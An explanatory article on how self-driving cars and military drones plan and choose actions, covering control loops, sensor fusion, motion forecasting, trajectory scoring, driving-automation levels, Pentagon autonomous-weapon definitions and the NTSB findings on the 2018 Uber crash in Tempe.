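# How self-driving cars and military drones choose their actions, and where humans still supervise them

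## The decision loop and the ways a person can supervise it

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes for at least part of a trip. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Armed forces use drones for surveillance, supply and strikes, and some models can navigate or pursue a target with little help from the ground. The software that chooses movements works in much the same way in cars and drones. It turns sensor readings into an estimate of the surroundings, forecasts how those surroundings may change, chooses a movement, carries out the first part of it and repeats the loop. People write the objective, set the destination, approve some actions beforehand and watch others as they happen. How much a person can achieve depends a good deal on which part of the loop they supervise and how fast that part runs.

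### Once round the loop

A car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, 40 metres short of a pedestrian crossing, as someone walks towards the kerb. Cameras, radar and often lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) provide raw readings. Perception software uses these to estimate the car's speed and its position in the lane. It also detects the pedestrian and estimates that they are two metres from the kerb, moving at walking pace. The prediction stage uses these estimates to forecast that the pedestrian will probably stop at the kerb but may step out.

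The planning software, or planner, then picks the trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the planner takes in the map, the car's position and the objects that perception has found. According to Autoware's *Planning component design*, it outputs a series of points about a tenth of a second apart, each with a desired position, velocity and acceleration. For the crossing, those points might describe a smooth stop just before the line. After a validation step, the control software works out the steering angle and acceleration that will keep the car on the trajectory, and an adapter turns these into accelerator, brake and steering commands for that particular vehicle.

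A drone flying a route runs the same loop with different components. In PX4, an open-source autopilot, an estimator combines sensor readings into the drone's position, velocity and attitude (its tilt and heading). The navigator stores the mission and supplies the next waypoint, which a trajectory generator converts into target positions, velocities and accelerations. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes the cascade of controllers that follows. They turn an error in position into a velocity command, an error in velocity into an acceleration command, and the acceleration into a tilt and a thrust. Further controllers turn the tilt into a rate of rotation, and a final step divides the work among the motors. If a gust pushes the drone two metres east, the controllers tilt it west until it is back on its line, without anyone having planned that tilt.

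The drone's loop lacks the prediction stage that the car's has. On a plain waypoint flight, the drone follows its route as if the air along it were empty, so it could hit a crane put up there last week unless it has obstacle sensing and a planner that uses it.

Engineers have long called this sequence "sense, plan, act", which makes it sound like something that happens once. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory on machines that act in the physical world, calls that reading misleading. The situation changes during a long cycle, so a rough estimate of the present can be more useful than a precise estimate of the past. The monograph also argues that each stage should pass on its uncertainty along with its best guess, because a planner that receives "two metres from the kerb" with no margin of error will treat the figure as exact. A planned path similarly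 needs times, because without them the control software cannot distinguish a car running slightly behind its plan from a plan that is out of date.

### Fast layers and slow layers

The stages run at different rates. Autoware's *Defining temporal performance metrics on components* sets a reference rate of 10 updates a second for the predictions that reach the planner. Autoware's documentation gives the same rate for new trajectories and 33 a second for control commands. In an older version of the software, each trajectory covered ten seconds by default. At those rates, the car would drive roughly the first hundredth of each trajectory before a new one replaced it. The planner looks further ahead so that the car does not speed up now and have to brake hard three seconds later.

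Drones need even faster inner loops, since a multicopter that stops correcting itself tips over. Most of the inertial sensor drivers in PX4 take 1,000 readings a second and combine them to publish 250 results a second, while the navigator runs much slower. When layers run at different rates, the software has to convert data passed between them. In the car design in *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026), for instance, the software resamples the planned trajectory to match the motion controller's time step.

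The slow decisions sit above all this. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, divide a car's planning into the route from start to destination, the behaviour (follow, change lane, yield) and the trajectory. They treat the route as essentially static because it does not depend on what the car in the next lane is doing. A car may keep the same route for a whole trip, and a drone may keep the same mission plan for minutes or hours.

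The crossing example shows why the speed of each layer matters. To stop within 40 metres from 50 kilometres an hour, the car must slow by about 2.4 metres per second every second, which passengers would hardly notice. If it holds its speed for one second before braking, it must slow by 3.7 metres per second every second. After two seconds the figure is 7.9, close to the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. *Physical AI* likewise argues that a planner with a good average time may still be unacceptable for avoiding collisions if it occasionally takes two seconds.

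A human supervisor who needs a second or more to notice a problem, understand it and respond cannot check 33 commands a second, let alone 250. So people mostly supervise the slower layers. They choose the destination, set the area in which a drone may fly, confirm a lane change or call off a mission. When a person intervenes in the fast layer, they usually replace part of it. A driver who grabs the wheel takes over steering entirely. A drone pilot takes over less. In some flight modes, PX4 bypasses the outer position loop but the inner loops keep balancing the aircraft, so even "manual" flight in those modes is largely automatic.

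A person can supervise a machine from the top layer of control only if the lower layers report back. *Physical AI* recommends that they report whether a command is feasible, how it is progressing and what has gone wrong. It also recommends that a local controller modify or reject any command that would push the machine past its limits, and give the reason. Without these reports, the person knows the plan but may know little about what the machine is doing.

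### What "best" means

Five terms describe the choice at the centre of the loop. The *state* is the numbers that describe the situation at one moment, such as the car's position, heading and speed. An *action* is something the machine can do in that situation, such as steer or accelerate by a given amount. A series of actions applied to a starting state produces a *trajectory*. A *cost function* gives each candidate trajectory a number for its risk, delay, discomfort and rule-breaking, and the machine chooses the trajectory with the lowest number. A *policy* is a rule or trained network that maps what the machine senses to an action.

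In words, the general problem is to choose the actions with the lowest expected cost, subject to constraints, which are limits that a trajectory may not break however good its score. In symbols, following Hu and colleagues with different letters and one addition:

$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_{N-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[c_N(s_N) + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} c_k(s_k,a_k)\right]$$

subject to

$$s_{k+1}=f(s_k,a_k), \qquad s_{\min}\le s_k\le s_{\max}, \qquad a_{\min}\le a_k\le a_{\max}, \qquad s_k\in F$$

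$s_k$ is the state at step $k$, $a_k$ is the action, and $N$ marks the end of the planning period. $c_k$ is the cost of one step, and $c_N$ is the cost of the final state. The first constraint requires each state to follow from the previous one according to $f$, a model of how the vehicle moves, so the planner cannot pick a path the vehicle physically cannot follow. The next two keep quantities such as speed and steering between lower and upper limits. The last keeps the vehicle in free space, $F$, the region where it touches nothing.

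The added symbol, $\mathbb{E}$, is the expected value, an average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Hu and colleagues write the problem for a single forecast, but a pedestrian could move in several ways, and the cost of driving on depends on which one happens. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of driving software designs, notes that planners often handle this with Markov decision processes, which model an action as leading to different next states with different probabilities. "Partially observable" versions also allow for a machine that cannot see the true state directly. The constraints are uncertain too, because free space a second from now is also a forecast. Someone has to decide how unlikely a collision must be before the software counts a spot as free.

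Suppose a car's software gives braking at a crossing a penalty of 2 points for delay and discomfort, whatever the pedestrian does. Driving on has no penalty if the pedestrian waits and a penalty of 1,000 points if they step out. Braking then has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance of stepping out is above 0.2 per cent. If a second car has the same sensors and forecast but uses 100 points instead of 1,000, its threshold is 2 per cent. When the chance is between 0.2 and 2 per cent, the first car brakes and the second drives on.

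The machine's choice is "best" according to an objective that people wrote down or that training extracted from data, and it can be no better than that objective. Solving the problem again in every cycle and applying only the first action is already a policy, because it links each estimated state to an action. Developers can also train a network to produce the actions directly. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo 1 as generating a sequence of steering and acceleration values that can be read as a trajectory. Developers need not specify a penalty for discomfort in such a system, but they still set an objective when they choose which driving it learns from and what counts as a good match.

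Tesla's *Article 39*, its safety case for European approval, states that the network behind the FSD (Supervised) feature learns patterns that imitate high-quality human driving. Tesla also asks for an exemption that would let the car exceed the speed limit it has detected in order to suit the surrounding traffic. The company examined 708 European samples in which the system went over that limit and reports that it stayed at or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98 per cent of high-speed cases. No amount of driving data can settle whether the car should fit in with other drivers, which would make this a good result, or obey the sign, which would make all 708 samples failures.

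### Who does what: driving levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known scheme for dividing the work of driving. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), and most of the argument about supervision concerns the middle ones. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and must step in without waiting for a prompt. At Level 3, the system does all of the driving under set conditions, and the person may stop watching the road but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures within its set conditions. If it cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as stopped at the roadside, without help from anyone in the car.

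The SAE levels of driving automation describe how responsibility is divided between the driver and the car, though people often read them as a ranking of how capable the car is. Tesla relies on this point when it classes FSD (Supervised) as Level 2. The feature handles city streets, junctions and roundabouts, but Tesla designed it to require an attentive driver, and that requirement determines the level. Tesla's reading of the standard is correct, although manufacturers have reasons to like a classification that leaves the driver responsible for supervising.

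The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car could run at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 4 while parking itself. It describes the role that the design expects of a person, so someone should be watching when a car is at Level 2, but they may not be. In SAE International's example, a driver who ignores the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver.

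### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons tend to use a different vocabulary. With a human *in the loop*, the machine cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene.

These terms fit single decisions better than whole machines. The driver of a Level 2 car is on the loop for steering and braking, but in the loop for lane changes if the car waits for a tap on the indicator before making them. A passenger in a Level 4 taxi is out of the loop for nearly everything except the destination.

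The Pentagon defines its own three categories in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a directive in force since January 2023. An *autonomous weapon system*, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further input from an operator. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected.

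A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, prioritize selected ones, time the shot and steer itself through the last part of its flight, provided that a person decides what to attack. "Fire and forget" missiles can qualify too. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, roughly matches "human in the loop" to the semi-autonomous category and says "human on the loop" comes closest to operator-supervised. The match is loose because a "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose its target, even though there may be no one who can call it back after launch.

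A key term in the directive is "specific target group", which includes a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a particular model of tank. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one, as members of a group that an operator selected. Like the stale estimate discussed earlier, the operator's decision is out of date by the time the drones act on it. The White House ordered the Pentagon in mid-2026 to review and update the directive within 90 days, but the 2023 text was still the public version in early December.

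The Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril, can fall into either of two categories depending on how it is used. According to Just Security, it can carry out an entire mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", someone who supervises and can intervene. Used that way, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once the drone has identified a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to engage or abort, which would make it semi-autonomous. This evidence comes from marketing and an interview, so it gives little information about what crews do in the field. Still, the difference between the two categories here is a procedure and a setting, either of which the user could change without modifying the airframe. US policy partly accounts for this, since a weapon with both modes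 generally needs the senior review that applies to autonomous weapons, even if its operators intend to approve every strike.

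## From sensor readings to a prediction of what happens next

In the crossing example, the planner used the pedestrian's distance from the kerb (two metres) and speed (walking pace). No single sensor on the car provides either figure. Software infers both by combining readings from sensors that fail in different conditions, then predicts what the pedestrian will do. If the figures are wrong, the planner will choose an action that suits them rather than the actual situation.

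### What each sensor measures

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light arriving from each direction. It is the only common car sensor that can read a speed limit sign or distinguish a red light from a green one. But a single image doesn't record distance, so software has to infer it from perspective, an object's apparent size or how the view shifts as the car moves. Cameras also depend on external light, and darkness or glare can ruin the picture.

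Lidar sends out laser pulses and times how long each one takes to come back. A pulse that returns after 267 billionths of a second has travelled to something 40 metres away and back. Many such pulses give a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings, by day or night because lidar supplies its own light. Radar does the same with radio waves, which give a coarser picture but pass through fog, rain and dust. Radar also measures speed directly, because the echo from an approaching object comes back at a slightly higher frequency (the Doppler effect). This works only for movement towards or away from the sensor, so someone walking straight across the road in front of the car produces almost no shift.

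An inertial measurement unit measures the car's own acceleration and rate of rotation, but not its surroundings. Software can add up the accelerations to get speed and position, but the errors add up too. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position out by 18 metres after a minute, which is one reason a drone that loses satellite positioning soon needs another reference. Cars often use a map for this. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how Uber made its maps. Staff drove each route manually while the sensors recorded kerbs, lane markings, signals and buildings. On later trips, the software matched what the sensors detected to those features to work out where the car was.

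### Combining readings over time

A standard way to merge a new reading with an existing estimate is the Kalman filter, which weights each according to its uncertainty. Suppose the software estimates that the car ahead is 40 metres away, with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared error, so a typical error is the square root of 4, or 2 metres. Radar then gives a reading of 42 metres with a variance of 1. The filter first computes the weight of the new reading, known as the gain:

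$$K=\frac{4}{4+1}=0.8$$

It then moves the estimate that fraction of the way towards the reading and reduces the variance:

$$40+0.8\,(42-40)=41.6, \qquad (1-0.8)\times 4=0.8$$

The new estimate is 41.6 metres with a variance of 0.8. It lies closer to the radar reading because the radar is more precise, and it is more certain than either source alone. Before the next reading, the filter predicts how the distance will have changed. If the car ahead is pulling away at 5 metres per second, the filter puts it at 42.1 metres a tenth of a second later, with a slightly larger variance because its driver may have braked. Practical filters track position, speed and heading together, so a series of position readings also improves the estimate of speed.

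The arithmetic is valid only if the reading came from the same car as the estimate. Given the two variances, the estimate and the reading would typically differ by about 2.2 metres, so a reading of 42 metres is unremarkable. A reading of 60 metres would differ from the estimate by nine times that amount, and the software should treat it as coming from a different object. Matching readings to cars is harder in dense traffic, where a tracker can attach one car's readings to another car's history.

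Besides tracking objects, many systems divide the nearby space into cells and estimate the probability that each one is occupied, which helps with a fallen ladder or anything else that fits no category. Lane structure comes from painted lines, kerbs and the map. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, does much of this with a trained network, part of what it calls its foundation model. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the network combines camera, lidar and radar inputs over time, and the wider model represents objects and road elements explicitly, which lets other software check them.

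The uncertainty that remains affects how the car drives. A cautious planner might allow for the car ahead being two typical errors closer than estimated. Before the radar reading, that meant planning for a car at 36 metres. Afterwards it means planning for one at 39.8 metres, so a single good reading has freed almost four metres of road. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, handle the uncertainty through the cost function. Their planner treats each forecast position as a blurred patch and works out the probability $P$ that the car would overlap with it. It then adds a penalty:

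$$C_{\text{risk}}=w_{\text{soft}}\,P+w_{\text{hard}}\,[P>\delta]$$

The bracket equals 1 if $P$ exceeds the threshold $\delta$ and 0 otherwise. The first term penalizes any increase in risk, and the second adds a large fixed penalty once the risk exceeds the threshold. An engineer has to choose $\delta$ and both weights.

### Several futures for each road user

A car approaching a junction may turn left or go straight on. The average of those two paths would run into the traffic island between them, so prediction models produce several possible paths for each road user, often six, and give each one a probability or confidence score.

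Training such a forecaster is hard because every recorded scene contains only one outcome. If training rewards only the network's closest guess to that outcome, the network tends to produce near-copies of the same path. *Mode-as-Sequence* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes each guess depend on the earlier ones. Its training method rewards the earliest guess that matches what happened and pushes the rest to cover other possibilities.

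One version of their system won Waymo's 2025 Interaction Prediction Challenge, which tests joint forecasts for road users who affect one another. The system predicted six joint futures per scene, and the closest one was off by an average of 0.77 metres over its length and 1.69 metres at its end. The next best end error in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues was 2.09 metres. In 38 per cent of cases, none of the six came close enough to count as a hit. The Waymo leaderboard averages these measures over forecasts of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, according to *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

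These figures overstate how accurate the forecaster would be on the road, because the scorer picks the closest of the six guesses with hindsight, which a car cannot do. *HiMAP* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for QCNet, a strong forecasting network, on a different dataset, Argoverse 2. The error at the end of the predicted path is 1.29 metres for the best of six guesses but 4.30 metres, about the length of a car, when the network gets only one.

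The confidence scores therefore matter a good deal. Zhou and colleagues do not require theirs to add up to 1 because, they argue, a planner needs only the ranking. That is hard to reconcile with a planner that weights each outcome by its probability. In the crossing example, the car should brake if the chance of the pedestrian stepping out is above 0.2 per cent. A ranking can show that stepping out is the second most likely future, but not whether its probability is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent.

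### How the car's own move changes the forecast

Many systems forecast everyone else's movements first and then plan around them. In dense traffic, the forecast may be that every driver will hold their speed, so every merge looks like a collision and the car waits indefinitely for a gap. Engineers call this the frozen robot problem. A human driver would edge towards the lane and see whether the car behind slows down.

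A planner can do something similar by requesting a separate forecast for each move it is considering. Mustafa and colleagues tested this in a simulator where other drivers ranged from cooperative to stubborn. Their planner completed 75 per cent of merges into an adjacent lane, against 37.5 per cent for a version that made its forecast before planning. The paper reports 20 runs, but 37.5 per cent of 20 is 7.5 merges, so these rates probably come from 16 runs.

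Forecasts that take the car's own plan into account can also make its driving reckless, because they may predict that others will always give way. In the same simulator, three simpler planners that used such forecasts crashed in 15 to 25 per cent of merges from a slip road, compared with 10 per cent for the forecast-first version. The full method, which considered several reactions to each possible move and updated their probabilities along the way, had no crashes in 20 runs, but a true crash rate of 10 per cent could also produce that result. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, likewise associates forecasts that depend on the car's plan with more aggressive driving, and forecasts that ignore it with more passive driving.

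How much it helps to forecast other drivers' responses to the car's own plan depends on the traffic. The planner in *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026) needs only one forecast for each of five candidate manoeuvres, because it assumes that other drivers respond to the general manoeuvre rather than to its exact path. It scored 89.07 out of 100 in 30 simulated lane changes, and 4.36 points less when the forecasts ignored the car's own plan, mostly because the car made less progress. On a broader set of difficult scenes, ignoring the plan made almost no difference. Crudely assuming that everyone keeps their current speed lowered the score there by only 1.24 points. In the lane changes, that assumption did slightly better than the trained forecaster that ignored the plan.

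### Cameras alone, or cameras with lidar, radar and maps

Tesla and Waymo disagree about which sensors a self-driving car needs. In May 2021, Tesla announced that it would remove radar from its US-built Model 3 and Model Y cars (IEEE Spectrum, *Tesla Places Big Bet on Vision-Only Self-Driving*), and it now relies on cameras. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, with overlapping views up to 500 metres away (Waymo, 2024). The previous generation had 29 cameras and five lidars (Highways News, *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*). Waymo has cut the total number of sensors by 42 per cent but still uses all three types.

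The case for using only cameras is that people drive with their eyes, so images should be enough for a car that can interpret them well. Another argument is cost. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, called lidars "expensive sensors that are unnecessary" in 2019 (Fortune, 2025). He has since argued that extra sensors make a car less safe, asking in August 2025, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" (Electrek, 2025). Musk added that this was why Waymo's cars could not drive on highways, but by February 2026 Waymo's driverless mileage included a growing network of freeways, according to *Waymo launches fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* (Awan, 2026).

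The Kalman example answers part of Musk's question. When two sensors give slightly different distances to the same car, the software can combine the readings, weighting each by its precision. But if radar indicates a stationary object and the camera shows an empty road, an average would be meaningless, and the software has to decide whether the object exists. A false alarm could make the car brake hard on a motorway. So Musk has identified a real engineering problem. Removing the radar eliminates the disagreement but not the camera's errors, and the car may then have no other sensor to reveal them.

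Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026) covers a talk in which Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argued against relying on cameras alone. He said that "weak sensing" makes safety improvements level off too early for a car that must be much safer than a human driver, though he accepted that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for a system meant to drive about as well as a person. He showed a dust storm in Phoenix in which the camera picked up almost nothing while lidar clearly showed a pedestrian at the roadside. In another case, a tree branch lodged on a car and the wipers couldn't remove it, but the car used its other sensors to drive back to the depot. Dolgov also said that each generation of Waymo's hardware had been much cheaper than the last.

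His examples are strong evidence that lidar and radar help when cameras fail. But they don't show how far cameras alone could improve, and they come from a company committed to using lidar and radar. Crash rates would be better evidence, but by August 2026 Tesla had driven only 380,000 miles without a driver, compared with Waymo's 220 million. Serious crashes are rare, so Tesla's mileage is too low to show much about how often its cars have them. The two companies also differ in their software, their maps and the streets they serve. Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai told Fortune that a statistical comparison isn't possible because there are no comparable safety metrics, and he would not say directly whether camera-only systems were safe enough for public roads.

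The dispute extends to maps. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a detailed map as a "prior", an estimate available before any sensor data arrives. The map helps in poor visibility and leaves more computing power for what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign, but someone must survey the streets before service starts and keep the map current. A car without such a map can in principle drive anywhere, but it has to work out the layout of every junction on arrival. Like any estimate in a Kalman filter, a map does harm if the software gives it too much weight. After overnight roadworks, for example, software that assigns a tiny variance to the old lane lines will discount what the cameras show.

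### The crash in Tempe

In the Tempe crash that the NTSB investigated, an Uber test car under software control struck and killed a woman on the evening of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and was following a route Uber had mapped in detail, so more types of sensor would probably not have prevented the crash.

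Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 metres away and the car was travelling at about 71 kilometres an hour. To stop in that distance, the car would have had to slow by about 1.8 metres per second every second, which is gentler than the stop in the crossing example. This is what the software did instead:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast or action |
|---|---|---|
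| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
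| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The software forecast an object's path from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its label. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. This was like restarting a Kalman filter from one reading, which gives a position but little information about sideways movement. The software could give a vehicle or bicycle the goal of following its lane, but it gave an object labelled "other" no goal and treated it as stationary. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Even if it had, it assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, although a steady track might have led it to forecast a crossing. So for more than four seconds, the software detected her moving but did not forecast that she would enter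 the car's lane.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, stopping in time would have required braking at roughly 8.4 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited its software to 7. It had also programmed a one-second delay, called action suppression, before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but the car did not alert her. When the second ended, the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, so it sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Volvo's emergency braking system might have helped, but Uber's system switched it off in automated mode. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, its system avoided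 a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three.

That left the operator to prevent the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down again about six seconds before impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and too little protection against the complacency that automation encourages. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of people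 in each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked its videos of operators.

Uber changed each part of this sequence before it resumed testing that December. Its software now kept an object's history when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. Uber dropped the one-second delay, let the car brake hard to lessen a crash it couldn't avoid, and left Volvo's system on. It also put a second person back in the car and monitored operators' attention in real time. When Uber reran the crash in simulation with newer software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped in time. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result shows that they fixed this failure but is little evidence about others.

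More recent forecasters still do worse when they lose an object's history. Xu and colleagues tested the forecaster QCNet without the links that connect each object's detections over time. The error in the end position of its best guess rose from 1.29 to 3.23 metres, and the share of cases with no guess within 2 metres rose from 16 to 52 per cent. Part of the decline occurred because QCNet had not been trained without the links, and some retraining without them brought the figures back to 1.49 metres and 21 per cent. Their own system, HiMAP, searches stored, unlabelled detections for the places an object probably came from, and reaches 1.33 metres and 17 per cent. It is a fallback for lost tracks and still needs the sensors to have detected the object earlier. After a complete loss of tracking, QCNet needed 1.3 to 1.4 seconds of new history to outperform HiMAP, which is longer than any label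 lasted in Tempe.

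## How candidate trajectories are generated and scored

A delivery van has stopped in a narrow two-way street and is blocking a self-driving car's lane. The car could wait for the van to move, pull out around it now, or let an oncoming car pass first. The planner has to generate trajectories the car could drive and score each one.

### Route, manoeuvre and trajectory

The software first plans a route using a digital map, which stores the roads as a network of lane segments, each with a value such as its travel time. It looks for the chain of segments to the destination with the lowest total. A standard method is A\* ("A star"), which dates from 1968. It keeps a list of partial routes and always extends the one with the lowest sum of time used so far and an optimistic estimate of the time remaining. If a partial route has used four minutes and needs at least three more, its sum is seven, and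 the search first extends any route with a sum of six.

The same search works on a scale of metres. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) uses A\* on a half-metre grid to find a path round parked cars. A path made of grid steps can have corners too sharp for any car, so a variant called hybrid A\* builds the path from short arcs within the car's turning limits.

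The route does not determine whether the car should stop behind the van or drive round it. This choice needs separate treatment because gradually changing one manoeuvre into the other would produce a trajectory that hits the van along the way. Timing involves the same kind of choice. On a graph with time along the bottom and the car's distance along its path up the side, the oncoming car fills a patch covering the stretch of road beside the van for the few seconds it is there. The line showing the car's own progress must go above the patch, which means going through the gap before the oncoming car arrives, or below it, which means waiting until it has left. One of Look's planners searches this graph for the line with the best score.

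The choice of trajectory sets the details, such as when to start steering and how much room to leave. Many planners choose the manoeuvre and trajectory together, by generating trajectories for several manoeuvres and selecting the one with the best score.

### Sampling along the lane

*Optimal Trajectory Generation for Dynamic Street Scenarios in a Frenet Frame* (Werling, Ziegler and colleagues, 2010) describes a method that planners still use. Its inputs are the lane's centre line, the car's current motion, forecasts for other vehicles, and a goal such as a desired speed or a car to follow. The planner represents each position by its distance along the centre line and its sideways offset from that line, so keeping to the lane means an offset of zero even on a bend.

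The planner picks a range of final offsets and durations, say one, two or three metres to the left within two, three or four seconds. It joins the car's present state to each of these with the curve that has the least total squared jerk. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt. Each sideways curve gets a cost:

$$C=k_j\int \text{jerk}^2\,dt+k_t\,T+k_d\,d^2$$

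$T$ is the time the movement takes, $d$ is the final distance from the centre line, and the three $k$s are weights. The planner generates and scores a set of forward movements in a similar way, then pairs every sideways movement with every forward one. Twelve of one and twenty of the other give 240 candidates. The planner discards any that accelerate too hard, turn too tightly or hit something, and the car follows the remaining candidate with the lowest score.

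Werling and colleagues use a yes-or-no check for collisions. They rejected penalties for being near an obstacle because these tend to be hard to tune and to make the car unpredictable. They add a safety margin to the car's outline and widen that margin for moments further in the future.

A planner that recalculates the trajectory ten times a second can switch to a different plan each time, which makes the car weave or overshoot. To prevent this, Werling and colleagues chose their curves and end times so that the rest of the previous trajectory is always among the new candidates and still scores best unless the situation has changed.

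Werling and colleagues drove a real car this way, but only without obstacles. In a simulated motorway test, they set the desired speed five metres per second above that of the traffic. When sideways and forward movements had similar weights, the car settled in behind the vehicle ahead. When sideways movement had a much lower weight, the car overtook slower vehicles and later drove in a way they call reckless. The system planned only three seconds ahead, so it could start overtaking without checking how the manoeuvre would end. They left longer-term decisions to a separate behaviour layer. Sampling can also miss the only safe trajectory if it falls between two samples.

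### Model predictive control

Model predictive control adjusts a trajectory instead of picking one from a list. In each cycle, a solver takes the constrained problem from the first section and gradually changes the planned steering and acceleration until no small change lowers the cost. The car carries out the first step of the plan, and the solver starts again from the new state.

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), mostly at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, give a full example of trajectory planning in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. The inputs are the car's position, heading and speed, the road edges, the speed limit, traffic lights, a reference path and up to three other road users. The solver outputs a three-second trajectory in 30 equal steps and a record of how much it relaxed each rule, so an engineer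 can later look up why the car crossed a line.

The median solution took 28 milliseconds, but the slowest of 28,131 took 5.74 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 kilometres an hour to travel 80 metres. Hajieghrary and colleagues then set the solver to stop after 90 milliseconds and return its best answer so far, which cut the longest time to 104 milliseconds. This left about 12 per cent of answers unfinished, and an unfinished answer may be physically impossible. In the worst case, the planned position was 15.5 metres from where the car's controls would have taken it. The team fixed this by running the first control through the vehicle model and using the resulting position.

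In a simulator replaying 150 scenes recorded by Waymo, the controller followed 16 safety and traffic rules about as well on average as the original human drivers. It did slightly worse on some, including the speed limit. The simulator gave the controller perfect perception, and the cost function had no term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs.

A solver that improves a trajectory in small steps can also miss a better one. If it starts with "stop behind the van", it cannot reach "drive round it", because every trajectory in between scores worse. Look's version runs the solver from several starting points, including a braking profile and copies of the path shifted left and right, and keeps the best-scoring result that hits nothing.

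### Scoring the blocked lane

Both methods need a cost function. For the van, it could have four terms:

$$C = 10{,}000\,P + T + D + R$$

$P$ is the probability of a collision, $T$ is the expected delay in seconds, $D$ is a penalty for discomfort, and $R$ is a penalty for breaking traffic rules, in this example by crossing the centre line. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Option | Collision | Delay | Comfort | Crossing the line | Total |
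|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Pass now | 40 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 49 |
| Pass after the oncoming car | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 19 |

Waiting carries a small risk of collision because someone could run into the back of the car. Passing after the oncoming car scores best by a wide margin. Pulling out now would save six seconds but raise the chance of a collision from 0.05 to 0.4 per cent. With these weights, a second of delay counts as much as a one in 10,000 chance of a crash.

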